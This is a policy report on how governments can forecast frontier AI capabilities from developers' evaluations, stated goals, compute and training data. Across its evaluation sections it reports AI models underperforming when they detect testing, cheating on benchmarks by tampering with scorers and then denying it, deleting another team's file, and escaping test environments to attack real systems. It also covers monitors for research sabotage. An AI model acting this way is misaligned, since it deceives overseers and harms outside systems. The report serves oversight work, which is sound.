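Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 14 months to saturate. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

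Beyond that point, large differences in capability produce tiny differences in score. In the index's formula, a rise from 97.6% to 99% represents as much progress as a rise from 50% to 71%, but on a 50-question test the first rise amounts to less than one question. METR ran into the same limit with its January suite, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Opus 4.6 had already solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and warn that they "are getting harder to measure".

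The official should replace a test before it saturates, perhaps when the best model scores above 70%, and have developers run the old and new tests on the same models for a while. Without that overlap, the official has to start the trend again. Recording the cost and number of attempts behind each solution also helps, because even when every model passes a test, these records can show that this year's model does so for a tenth of what last year's cost.

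### Ability that tests fail to bring out

Elicitation can change a result even when the model and the tasks stay the same. When METR moved its tests to different software, its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Most of the differences METR found could be due to chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software. A company that improves its testing tools can therefore appear to have improved its model.

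Governments should ask developers for two scores, one measured with the same tools and budget for every model, and the other with the best tools and largest budget the developer has. The trend in the fixed score reflects changes in the models alone. The best-effort score is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, and if it rises faster than the fixed score, the developer is learning to get more out of its models without retraining them.

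A harder case is a model that performs worse than it could because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, argued in May 2026 that this undermines security assessments, and that evaluators need white-box access, which lets them inspect a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Without noticing the problem, forecasters may see a flat trend until the model does something in real use that it never did in testing.

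METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on GPT-5's evaluation results. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A government can ask for both checks. It can also look for a score that drops from one saved version of a model to the next, or for a model that fails tests of work that the company's staff give it every day. Either is a reason to test further, though not proof of deliberate underperformance, since training on one skill can damage another. If a short period of extra training on similar tasks makes the score jump, the model probably had most of the ability already.

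### Cheating

Models can also score higher than their abilities justify, sometimes because test questions ended up in their training data (contamination). Models that use tools can cheat during the test itself, for example by finding the answer online or tampering with the program that scores them. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

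The rates vary too much for a forecaster to apply one correction to every model, and cheating is common on the tests that matter to the cyber agency. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking challenges. In the basic set-up, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

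Suppose an older model honestly solved 26% of a test and a newer one passed 42%. If the newer model cheated on about 38% of its passes, it honestly solved no more of the test than the older one did. Telling models not to cheat only partly solves the problem. In Kouremetis's study, increasingly strict instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of those instructions. Developers therefore need to check the records of successful attempts, particularly on long tasks. On METR's tasks over eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

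The return should describe how the developer checked for cheating, because the method affects how much is found. The US standards agency NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of records from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. That figure covers different models and includes all attempts, not only successful ones, but a less thorough check would also produce a low figure.

Officials shouldn't discard the cheating attempts after correcting the score. A model that breaks into the scoring system has failed the assigned task and demonstrated a hacking ability, and the cyber agency needs to know both. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites several recent incidents in which models told only to complete a cyber evaluation attacked real systems outside it.

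### Tests run by developers and by governments

A government that runs its own evaluations can test every company's model the same way and keep the questions secret. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it with the filters against cyber misuse switched off and found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Because AISI ran the same test on all three, the comparison is much more reliable than one between scores OpenAI had produced at different times with different tools.

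Developers can test their models in ways that a government can't easily match. They know which tools suit the model, can give it more attempts, and can train it further on a task to see what it can do. They can also test it on real work inside the company. For forecasting, the best arrangement is for developers to supply most of the results and for the government to repeat a few, chosen without notice. If the government's scores are consistently ten points lower than the developers', it can correct for the difference. If they are lower for only one company, it should ask that company why.

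Outside evaluators can fill part of the gap, but the government should ask for the evidence they saw as well as what they published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a forecaster who wants to update them next quarter needs the underlying numbers.

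Testing a finished model can't replace evaluation results from during training. Even thorough testing gives officials a single data point. It doesn't show when an ability appeared, how quickly it was growing, or how smaller versions performed. The testing also happens late. If an ability appeared in March and the government received the model in July, officials couldn't detect it until four months after the developer could have.

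Model versions saved during training solve only part of this problem, because they too may arrive late. When a test saturates, though, officials can also have the developer run its replacement on versions saved a year earlier. This gives the new test a trend from the start, provided the developer kept the old versions and the tools needed to run them.

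## Asking what a model is meant to do

A developer can test a model only after at least partly training it, but decides what it wants from the model much earlier. A model's intended function is what the developer says it is building the model to do, including any use inside the company. If an official asked about it, four people at Halden could honestly give four different answers.

| What the answer describes | What Halden might say | Value for a forecast |
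|---|---|---|
| Marketing | "A trusted partner for every team" | None |
| Intended users and tasks | Banks and software companies, for maintaining old code | Low |
| Training objectives and rewards | A third of reinforcement learning is on repairing code, with a point for each hidden test passed | High for the direction of progress |
| Expected capability | A score of 45% on a set of hard programming tasks, with an 80% chance of between 35% and 58% | High for the level |

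A developer's marketing description would fit almost any model. The intended users and tasks are slightly more informative, because a company that plans to sell to banks will test its model on banking work and fix the failures it finds, although customers soon put the model to other uses.

Training objectives are much better evidence because they help to cause the model's abilities. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, whether or not the company mentions that behaviour in its product plans. An expected capability level is already a forecast, made by staff who know the model's compute, data and methods, and how smaller related models scored. The official therefore benefits from those facts even if the company won't disclose them individually.

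### Why purpose can predict ability

Developers can quickly change what they direct post-training toward. At a workshop that CSET ran in July 2025, an employee of a frontier AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than one person could have built by hand. An environment is a simulated setting where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. A company that decided in March to train a model for hacking could have its training tasks within weeks. An official who asked in April what the model was meant to do would learn of the plan before it affected any test result.

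Purpose is most informative for specialised models. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, so officials can tell without testing it that it can't break into a computer network. Asking about purpose also helps officials find models they would miss if they asked only about large training runs, such as a biology model that may matter a great deal to a biosecurity agency even though it was trained with a tiny fraction of a frontier model's compute.

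For general-purpose models, officials should read a stated purpose broadly. Finding and repairing a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as exploiting it, so a plan to build an autonomous software engineer is also evidence about how well the model will hack. The cyber agency would miss this if it only searched the developer's answer for the word "cyber".

Stated plans often come with a date, too, so an official can later check whether the company did what it said it would.

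### How public goals for AI research have turned out

The best-known plans with target dates are for automating AI research. In October 2025 Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

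On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that the company defines a research intern as an AI system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's original remark didn't include a definition, so OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it had been met. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed.

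If OpenAI had published the definition in 2025, it would have helped forecasters, because a company's goal can contain information that a public trend lacks. The longest time horizon METR had measured by January 2026 was about five hours. By September, that would have grown to 11 hours if it doubled every seven months, or to 20 hours (two and a half working days) if it doubled every four. A goal of "a few days" would have suggested that OpenAI expected the faster trend. This comparison is rough, because METR's tasks are tidier than research and its main measure requires success only half the time.

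OpenAI also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. As eWeek points out, this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still decide what needs doing, and several agents then work on separate parts of it. An agent-workday could also produce much less than a researcher's day.

The goal for March 2028 is vaguer. Altman has described it as both a "legitimate" and a "true automated" AI researcher, while IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic as estimates that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. Building a system that can do one researcher's job is a much easier goal than replacing all of a company's researchers. With 15 months left, an official should ask OpenAI to name the test now and to estimate its probability of passing, since "plausible" could mean 20% or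 80%.

Anthropic has a threshold closer to a measurement. Chan and colleagues cite its safety policy, which refers to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. METR found in October 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. This doesn't establish whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, because METR compared the current rate with that of March 2024 to October 2025 and attributed only part of the speed-up to AI.

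Other evidence suggests rapid but incomplete progress. IFP describes an open-ended project on an unsolved problem in AI safety. Given five to seven days each, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. IFP also cites an estimate from a simple METR model that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. That is four years later than the companies' date, although the two dates are for slightly different outcomes. The companies' date seems better as the early end of a forecast than as its centre. But it would be a mistake to ignore it, because OpenAI says it met its first goal on time and because outside forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress.

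A company may also miss its target date because it chose to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, on the same weekend that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If OpenAI did slow down and had no automated researcher by March 2028, forecasters would learn little from the missed date about how hard it is to build one. The official should therefore ask what each goal assumes about compute, staff and pace.

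### Abilities that nobody planned

The main objection to asking about purpose is that developers train a frontier model on a wide range of text and tasks and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than building its abilities one at a time. Barnett and Thiergart quote Altman as saying that predicting a model's capabilities before training it is "like a fun guessing game for us".

Altman made that remark in 2023, the same year OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's average score on a set of programming problems. The two statements are compatible because developers can often predict an average over many familiar tasks but are much worse at predicting which new abilities will appear. In July 2026, OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which no honest statement of their purpose would have included.

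Suppose that developers train 12 of 100 new models to be good at hacking and succeed with ten, and that another 20 models pick up the skill without anyone aiming for it, so 30 are good at hacking in total. If every developer answers honestly when asked whether it trained its model for hacking, a "yes" raises the chance that the model is good at hacking from 30% to 83% (ten of 12). A "no" lowers it only to 23% (20 of 88).

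If half the developers who trained their models for hacking deny it, however, a "no" lowers the chance only from 30% to 27%, so the answer is of little use.

A developer could mislead the government about a model's purpose without lying. Halden could call the same project "offensive cyber", "security research" or "advanced software engineering", and defend any of the three. Companies also have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down their progress. CSET notes that they may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment, while Chan and colleagues warn that they could understate how far they have automated research for fear that the government will intervene. An official can look for such distortions by comparing a company's confidential answers with what it tells investors and job applicants. If Halden tells investors that AI will soon run its laboratory but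 tells the government that AI is a minor aid, the official can ask it to explain the difference.

### Questions with checkable answers

Officials can avoid much of this trouble by asking what the developer has done or expects to measure, instead of what it intends. Three kinds of question are especially useful.

**Compute by domain.** An official can ask how much post-training compute the developer used for each kind of task. The official needs amounts as well as percentages, because total compute can also change. Suppose Halden used 2% of its previous model's reinforcement learning compute on cyber tasks and 8% of its new model's. The share rose fourfold, but total reinforcement learning compute also grew, from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute for cyber tasks therefore rose 36-fold, from 2 × 10^23 to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

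The number of tasks or environments is a poor substitute for compute, since one employee with AI tools can create a thousand of them. Compute is harder to inflate or hide because the company has to account for its chips in the company-wide split described earlier. The main weakness is that the company has to sort tasks into domains, and some tasks fit more than one. For example, finding and triggering a flaw in a program could count as either software engineering or hacking. The simplest rule is to count each task under every domain it fits, even though the shares will then add up to more than 100%.

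**Rewards.** A task's scoring rule shows what the developer is teaching more clearly than the task's name does. Suppose Halden has an environment called "network security" that gives the model a point for reaching a target computer and takes one away whenever the defenders notice it. Halden is training that model to break in undetected. An environment with the same name would train the model for defence if it instead gave points for closing the route an intruder had used.

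Rewards are better evidence of what a model is being trained to do than of whether the training works. The model may fail to learn the task, or may learn to cheat the scoring program, so officials also need test results.

Before training starts, the developer can predict the model's score on each evaluation the government cares about, with a range that it thinks has an 80% chance of containing the result. It can also give the probability of an event, such as the model solving Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks. With each prediction, the developer should state the planned compute, the test settings and the number of attempts, since a change in any of them could explain why the prediction was wrong. The government should keep a dated copy.

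These predictions use the developer's private knowledge without requiring it to reveal a method or a dataset. They also make it riskier for the developer to slant its answers. A company could predict low scores to avoid attention, but if its models beat the prediction four times in a row, officials could adjust its fifth prediction. A company could also avoid being wrong by predicting a range from 5% to 95%, which is too wide to be useful. The government therefore needs a scoring method that rewards narrow ranges as well as correct ones.

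Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that nobody had a track record of accurately forecasting future models' capabilities, and that there might be few generations left to build one before models became dangerous. Governments should therefore start now by asking developers to predict ordinary skills, with many predictions for each model. A developer that trains four models a year and makes 20 predictions for each will have a record of 80 predictions within a year, although the predictions for any one model will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

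The request could read:

Governments should ask developers for four things for each frontier model they have planned or are training. First, developers should report the reinforcement learning compute, in FLOP, that they plan to use and have used for software engineering, cyber, biology and chemistry, mathematics, AI research, persuasion and other work. They should count a task under every domain it fits, also give the total without double counting, and provide the same figures for their previous model. Second, they should explain what earns and loses reward in each domain. They should also let government staff read 20 randomly chosen tasks and their scoring rules. Third, before training starts, they should predict the model's score on each listed evaluation, giving a median, an 80% range, the test settings and the compute they assume. They should predict again after pretraining, or if their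 planned compute changes by more than 25%, without withdrawing the earlier prediction. Fourth, they should list any dated goals for their models' abilities that they have given to staff, investors or the public. For each goal, they should name the test that would show they have met it and give their probability of meeting it on time.

Item 2 is the most sensitive. If a developer refuses to answer it, items 1 and 3 are still worth having.

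### Using models to do AI research

Governments should ask separately about any plan to use a model for AI research, because this use could make all later models improve faster. Every forecast that extends an existing trend would then be too slow. If time horizons began doubling every two months instead of every four, for example, models would reach any given length of task in half the time the old trend implied.

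A company can automate a great deal of work without speeding up by much. Suppose an experiment takes 100 hours from idea to result, 40 of which are coding. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the experiment still takes 64 hours, so research is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave 60 hours of choosing ideas, waiting for results and interpreting them. CSET calls this the Amdahl's law model, after a rule in computer science about bottlenecks. It also describes three other possibilities:

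- AI takes over the remaining tasks too, and progress accelerates sharply.
- AI takes over more and more tasks, but each improvement becomes so much harder to find that progress levels off.
- Researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if progress is fast.

These possibilities can look alike in the early stages, and CSET concludes that new data may not settle which is correct.

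In October 2026 the news site Decrypt reported, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

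In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts could both be true. AI might be doing a lot to keep progress on trend while each new gain becomes harder to find. The company may also be releasing models more often without larger total gains in capability. The October account should carry more weight for now because it came with measurements. An official could test the November account by asking for the index's monthly values since October and a breakdown of recent gains by cause.

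### Measuring the automation of AI research

Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed their 14 measures in March 2026 to track this kind of change. Four concern oversight alone: whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI system told to sabotage research, how models behave in tests for misaligned behaviour, how often AI-produced work has defects, and how often AI systems have tried to subvert real research. The other ten can help a forecaster. The table gives the paper's ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

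| Measure | Possible sign of automation or faster progress | Why it can mislead | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tests | Scores rise | Real research is messier | High | Low |
| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | AI alone does best | Results depend on the people's skill | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | The same score takes less compute each year | Larger training runs can also cause this | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
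| Staff surveys | Staff report bigger time savings | People misjudge their own productivity | High | Low |
| AI's role in major decisions | Managers adopt AI recommendations almost unchanged | Staff may play down AI's role | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time | Less coding, more directing of AI | Company priorities change too | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Number and performance of researchers | Fewer researchers, or wider gaps between them | Hiring may continue until AI can do the last human tasks | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
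| Compute by activity | More compute for internal AI agents | Companies classify work differently | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | The share rises | Chip prices and large training runs also affect it | High | Moderate |
| List of actions AI may take | More actions need no approval | Practice may differ from policy | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Most of these work best in combination. Suppose Halden spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and other research costs, so compute's share is 80%. A year later it spends $12 billion and $1.5 billion, and the share is 89%. The increase could mean that Halden is replacing people with machines, or it could come from one large training run. If $7 billion of the compute spending went on such a run, compute's share of the remaining spending is only 77%. The official needs figures for compute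 by activity to tell which explanation is right.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect four measures: AI's role in major decisions, attempts at subversion, compute by activity and compute's share of spending. A forecaster should add compute efficiency, because it measures the pace of progress, while the other four mostly measure how much AI is doing or how safely. If AI does twice as much of the research but efficiency improves no faster, people or chips are probably still the bottleneck.

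Data on how researchers spend their time is also useful, because it can reveal the bottleneck. If researchers stop coding and move to new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, this fits CSET's picture of people remaining central. If they spend increasing time reviewing AI's output, the pace of research could jump as soon as the company decides to review less.

Many of these measures lag behind events. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over nearly all research tasks while progress is still limited by one task that humans do, such as setting the overall direction. If AI then took over that task too, the measures would barely move, but progress could accelerate dramatically. Tests of how well models choose research ideas may therefore give earlier warning than another measure of coding, though CSET reported in January 2026 that it knew of no benchmarks for coming up with ideas or leading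 research.

### Quarterly reports and sudden changes

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed that each large developer file a confidential report every quarter on its automation of AI research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* bases this schedule on US securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and to report major events within days.

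The quarterly reports would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each category of research. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work their AI systems had done, but only as a supplement. This ordering is sensible, and OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays belongs among the supplements because it depends on how the company counts an agent's workday.

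Developers would also report how much of the AI's work people check. ARI would ask whether people can and do step in before the company uses an AI system's output, and whether the rules keep people in control of autonomous decisions. It would ask whether the output arrives slowly enough for reviewers to assess it properly, and whether they have the information and resources they need. It would also ask for a number, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

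ARI includes the review figures mainly for safety, but they would help forecasters too. If Halden's staff reviewed 40% of the AI's output last quarter and 5% this quarter, while output tripled, human review now limits the pace of Halden's research less than it did.

The four-day reports matter because AI development is moving fast enough for a lot to change within a quarter. Suppose Halden's staff start using a new internal model in early April, and the share of research compute going to experiments that AI designed and ran rises from 15% to 50% within two weeks. The government could learn of this in April from a four-day report, rather than in July at the earliest from a quarterly one.

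It is hard to decide what counts as "material". ARI would leave such details to later rules, and a company could argue for weeks over whether a change qualified. A numerical trigger would prevent most of these arguments. It should apply to a figure that the company already tracks every week, because the four days begin only when the company discovers the change.

Developers may object to the details, but at least one has accepted the principle. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that frontier developers share appropriate measurements of recursive self-improvement with CAISI, and acknowledges that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure it. An official could therefore begin with a voluntary request:

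> **For AI research inside the company, each quarter:**
>
> 5. Give the compute used for experiments that AI designed and ran without a person approving each one, and for experiments that people designed.
> 6. Give the share of code changes that AI completed alone, and the share of AI-produced code and analysis that a person examined.
> 7. Say how much compute you now need to reach a fixed score on each of two named tests, and how much you needed a year ago.
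> 8. Estimate how researchers divide their time among coding, choosing and designing experiments, interpreting results, directing AI and reviewing its work.
>
> **Within four business days:**
>
> 9. Tell us if the share of experiment compute used for AI-designed experiments, or either share in item 6, has changed by more than ten percentage points since your last report.

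## Asking about training data

Training data is the hardest of the four kinds of information to collect. Lawsuits and disclosure laws have mostly concerned its provenance, meaning where the data came from and how the developer obtained and processed it. For a forecast, the amount of text, the subjects it covered and what the developer removed matter much more than who owned it.

### Amount and repetition

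Halden's 52 trillion tokens, the count used earlier to check its compute figure, may include repeats, because a model can train on the same text several times. The official therefore also needs the number of unique tokens, counted after Halden has filtered the text and removed duplicates. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out what the repeats are worth. With up to four passes over the data, loss was almost as low as with the same amount of fresh text. Each further pass helped less, and by about 40 passes the benefit had nearly gone. For U unique tokens and n passes, their formula is:

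> fresh-text equivalent = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(n − 1) / 15.4))]

In every row of the table below, Halden's model processes 52 trillion tokens and uses the same compute.

| Unique tokens | Passes | Equivalent in fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 52 trillion | 1 | 52 trillion |
| 13 trillion | 4 | 48 trillion |
| 3.25 trillion | 16 | 34 trillion |
| 1.3 trillion | 40 | 20 trillion |

The number of unique tokens also shows whether data is running short. Suppose Halden has 13 trillion unique tokens and plans a model with 100 times the compute. If parameters and data grow by the same factor, the model needs 520 trillion tokens, or 40 passes over the data. Those 40 passes would be worth only about 197 trillion tokens of fresh text. A forecaster who didn't know about the repeats would overestimate the new model's capabilities.

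*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the world's public human-written text comes to about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Muennighoff's tests of repeated text used models with at most nine billion parameters, and better methods may get more out of repetition. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (*Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, 2025) combined several models and used much stronger penalties against memorising. They estimated that the ordinary method would need about five times as much data to match the result. They used just 200 million tokens, so the gain could be different at Halden's scale. The official can ask Halden for its own small-model results with one, four and 16 passes over the same text.

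### The mix of subjects

Models learn little about subjects that rarely appear in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in a trivia test. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had 10,000.

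Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, was trained on an unusual mix of data, 40% of which was text written by other AI models. Much of that text consisted of reasoning exercises. According to Microsoft's technical report, Phi-4 scored 80% on a set of competition maths problems, while GPT-4o, which had written much of Phi-4's training text, scored 75%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o 39%. Part of that gap is because Phi-4 is small and Microsoft trained it to decline questions when unsure. Still, anyone who had seen the data mix in advance could have guessed that Phi-4 would do better on the maths problems than on SimpleQA.

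Officials need to know the amount of training data on each subject as well as its share of the total, as they do for compute. Two developers could label the same page differently, one as "biology" and the other as "medicine". A government can avoid this by giving every developer the same classification program to run on a random sample of a million documents from its training data. A subject found in one document in a thousand would appear in about 1,000 of them, enough to estimate its share to within about 6% of its true value.

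### Hazardous material

Removing data can change a forecast more than adding it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. A keyword list flagged documents, which a classifier could then review. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed material, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. They also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of extra training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

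However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone provided it, for example through a search tool. A biosecurity agency therefore needs one forecast for the model alone and another for the model with a search tool.

Filtering may also be only partly effective. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

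The evidence on biological models is less encouraging. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and has up to 40 billion parameters. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and reported that the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. Black and colleagues (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025) then trained the 7-billion-parameter version on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. Its performance improved even on viruses it had not been trained on, and it gained some ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, although that virus was not in the extra data. *GeneBreaker* (2025) reported that the 40-billion-parameter version could be made to produce DNA resembling known disease-causing viruses without any retraining, with a success rate of up to 60%.

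These attacks don't establish that someone could use Evo 2 to make a working virus. But they suggest that when a developer says it removed viruses from the training data of an open-weight model, a biosecurity agency should lower its forecast only modestly, unless the developer has also tested how easily others can restore the ability. The official should ask for that test, and for the scores of two small models, one trained with the filter and one without. The official should also ask whether the developer has an unfiltered version for its own use.

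A similar filter would be much less informative for the cyber agency. Developers could remove collections of attack code, but a model that is good at programming can work out much of what was removed.

### Synthetic data, user data and training tasks

Leading developers all start with much the same web data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both list Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The newer kinds of data differ more between companies, and developers make or buy them to improve particular skills. A forecaster may therefore learn more about the next model from these data than from another description of the web crawl.

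**Synthetic text.** OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra, along with specialised internal and third-party models for subjects and tasks where data was scarce. A list of those subjects would show which weaknesses the company was trying to fix. Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models wrote some of the data for Claude Opus 5. If such a model is stronger than any on the market, outsiders will underestimate how good the data is.

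Forecasters shouldn't simply add synthetic tokens to human-written ones in the repetition formula. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models got worse when each generation trained mostly on the previous generation's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that keeping the original human data alongside the synthetic text prevented this. The outcome also depends on whether anyone checks the text. A program can test synthetic code before it goes into training, but there is no easy way to check a million synthetic history essays.

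**User interactions.** Records of people using a model show where it failed and how users corrected it. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and on data from its own employees' use of internal models. The employee data could be especially useful for forecasting the automation of AI research, since much of their work is AI research.

**Tasks and environments.** In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2025) described using AI to create more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The number of environments is a poor measure of effort, as the previous section explained, but their variety and difficulty are worth knowing. Suppose Halden trained its model last year on tasks that typically take a skilled person 20 minutes, and this year on tasks that typically take six hours. The company is evidently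 trying to raise its model's time horizon, and the official can learn this before there are any test results.

Some of these tasks come from people. OpenAI hired experienced professionals to create data representing "real-world knowledge work". A forecaster should expect GPT-6 Astra's successors to improve at office tasks, and could be more specific if OpenAI disclosed which professions it hired from.

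### Contamination and practice for the test

Contamination makes test scores misleading. Suppose a test has 500 questions and Halden's training data included copies of 60 of them. If the model answers 95% of those correctly and 50% of the rest, it scores about 55% overall. The official should ask for all three scores. The 60 leaked questions might also be easier than the rest, so Halden should report the same scores for an older model that wasn't trained on them.

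Developers usually look for contamination by searching for strings of words that appear in both the test and the training data, which misses reworded copies. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on paraphrased test questions. It matched GPT-4's scores, and a search for shared strings did not detect the copies. They recommended finding the training texts most similar to each question and having a strong language model judge whether any are rewordings of it.

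Another way to check whether models have memorised a test is to give them new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI wrote new school maths problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on these than on GSM8K, but the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old test.

A developer can also raise a model's test scores without copying the test's questions, by training it on the same kind of task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared models trained before and after November 2023. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and about 17 points higher on GSM8K. When every model received the same extra training on each kind of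 task, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

A forecaster who attributed those gains to better methods would have overestimated algorithmic progress. Practice also enabled smaller models to do the tasks, so some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly now looked gradual.

Practice can raise a model's score by making it more capable. If Halden trains its model on simulated networks and the model becomes better at breaking into them, the cyber agency should take the new score seriously. But it should not assume that the model's other abilities have improved by as much, or that the next model will gain as much again from practice. To separate the effect of practice from general progress, Halden could give its older model the same practice and test it again.

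The overlap check should therefore cover pretraining data, synthetic text and reinforcement learning tasks, and look for exact and reworded copies. Halden should also say when it began training on tasks of the same kind. For a secret government test, officials could run the search themselves on the company's premises, so that the company never sees the questions.

### Missing records and reasons for secrecy

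Even an honest developer will find it difficult to describe its training data, because nobody can read 52 trillion tokens. Every description depends on samples, automatic labels and whatever records the company kept.

Those records are often poor. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of AI datasets, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. On popular hosting sites, licence information was missing for over 70% of datasets and wrong in over half the cases. The group later audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets and found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences themselves, but more than 80% of the underlying content carried restrictions on commercial use. These were public datasets, and companies may keep better records of data they bought or collected themselves.

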